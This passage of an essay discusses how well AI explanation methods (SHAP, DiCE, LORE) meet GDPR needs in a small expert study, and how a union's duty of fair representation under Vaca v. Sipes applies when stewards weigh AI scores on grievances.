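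They saw SHAP scores and the output of two other methods, DiCE and LORE. DiCE generates several altered versions of a case that would get a different result. LORE gives one rule that explains the decision and another that would lead to the opposite decision. In the grievance example, LORE's first rule might be "If the employer missed the deadline and a witness supports the member, the case is more likely than not to succeed." The second might be "If the member has a prior warning and no witness, it is more likely to fail." Both rules hold for the grievance tool whatever the other factors are.

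The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not name one method that complied. The experts' views on whether an explanation met the GDPR's requirements depended closely on whether it would help the customer use her rights.

That standard seems right to me, and it explains why a technically correct display can fail. A customer could learn from SHAP scores that her savings counted against her, but to contest the decision she would need to know what figure the bank had on record and how to correct it. DiCE could show her that a smaller loan would have been approved, which would help her reapply but not prove that the refusal was wrong.

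The study is small, and the researchers tested explanations meant for ordinary bank customers on experts chosen for their knowledge of law and AI. If these experts struggled with the displays, most customers probably would too. The bank was hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that it gave explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them, although they discussed with the experts how the bank's interests might conflict with the customer's. The experts were therefore judging whether a truthful explanation would be good enough. A real customer would first have to find out whether the explanation was truthful, and she couldn't learn that from the display.

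### A union's duty to its members

A union that drops a grievance owes the member more than a data protection notice. In the United States, courts established its duty of fair representation long before AI scores existed. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Vaca v. Sipes*. A meat-packing company had dismissed Benjamin Owens because of his high blood pressure. His union pursued the grievance through several steps and paid for a new medical examination, but declined to go to arbitration when the results didn't support him.

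A jury found that Owens had been fit to work, but the Supreme Court ruled that this did not prove the union had breached its duty. That depended on how the union had handled his grievance. A union may not handle a good grievance in a perfunctory way, but it may reach an honest and reasoned decision that turns out to be wrong.

Applying this to an AI score takes some guesswork. A steward who investigated the facts, considered a 40% estimate along with the other evidence and recorded her reasons would have acted much like Owens's union. A union that dropped every case below 50% without opening the file would be easier to accuse of perfunctory handling, even if its scores were perfectly calibrated. That calibration would show that the union was right about such cases on average, but a member could still object that nobody had examined her case.

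The stated reasons could also become evidence. Suppose a narration includes the statement that arbitrators dislike cases with a single witness, and the steward copies it into her letter to the member. If the member sues, the union may have to defend a reason that came from neither the steward's investigation nor the tool's calculation. The MCO guide's advice to keep a written record of objective reasons is more important when the steward uses a tool. The record should include the score, any part it played in the decision, and what the steward checked for herself.

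If the steward's actual reason was that the witness had withdrawn, the letter should say so. The member may know of another co-worker who saw what happened, and she can then ask the union to reconsider before the arbitration deadline.
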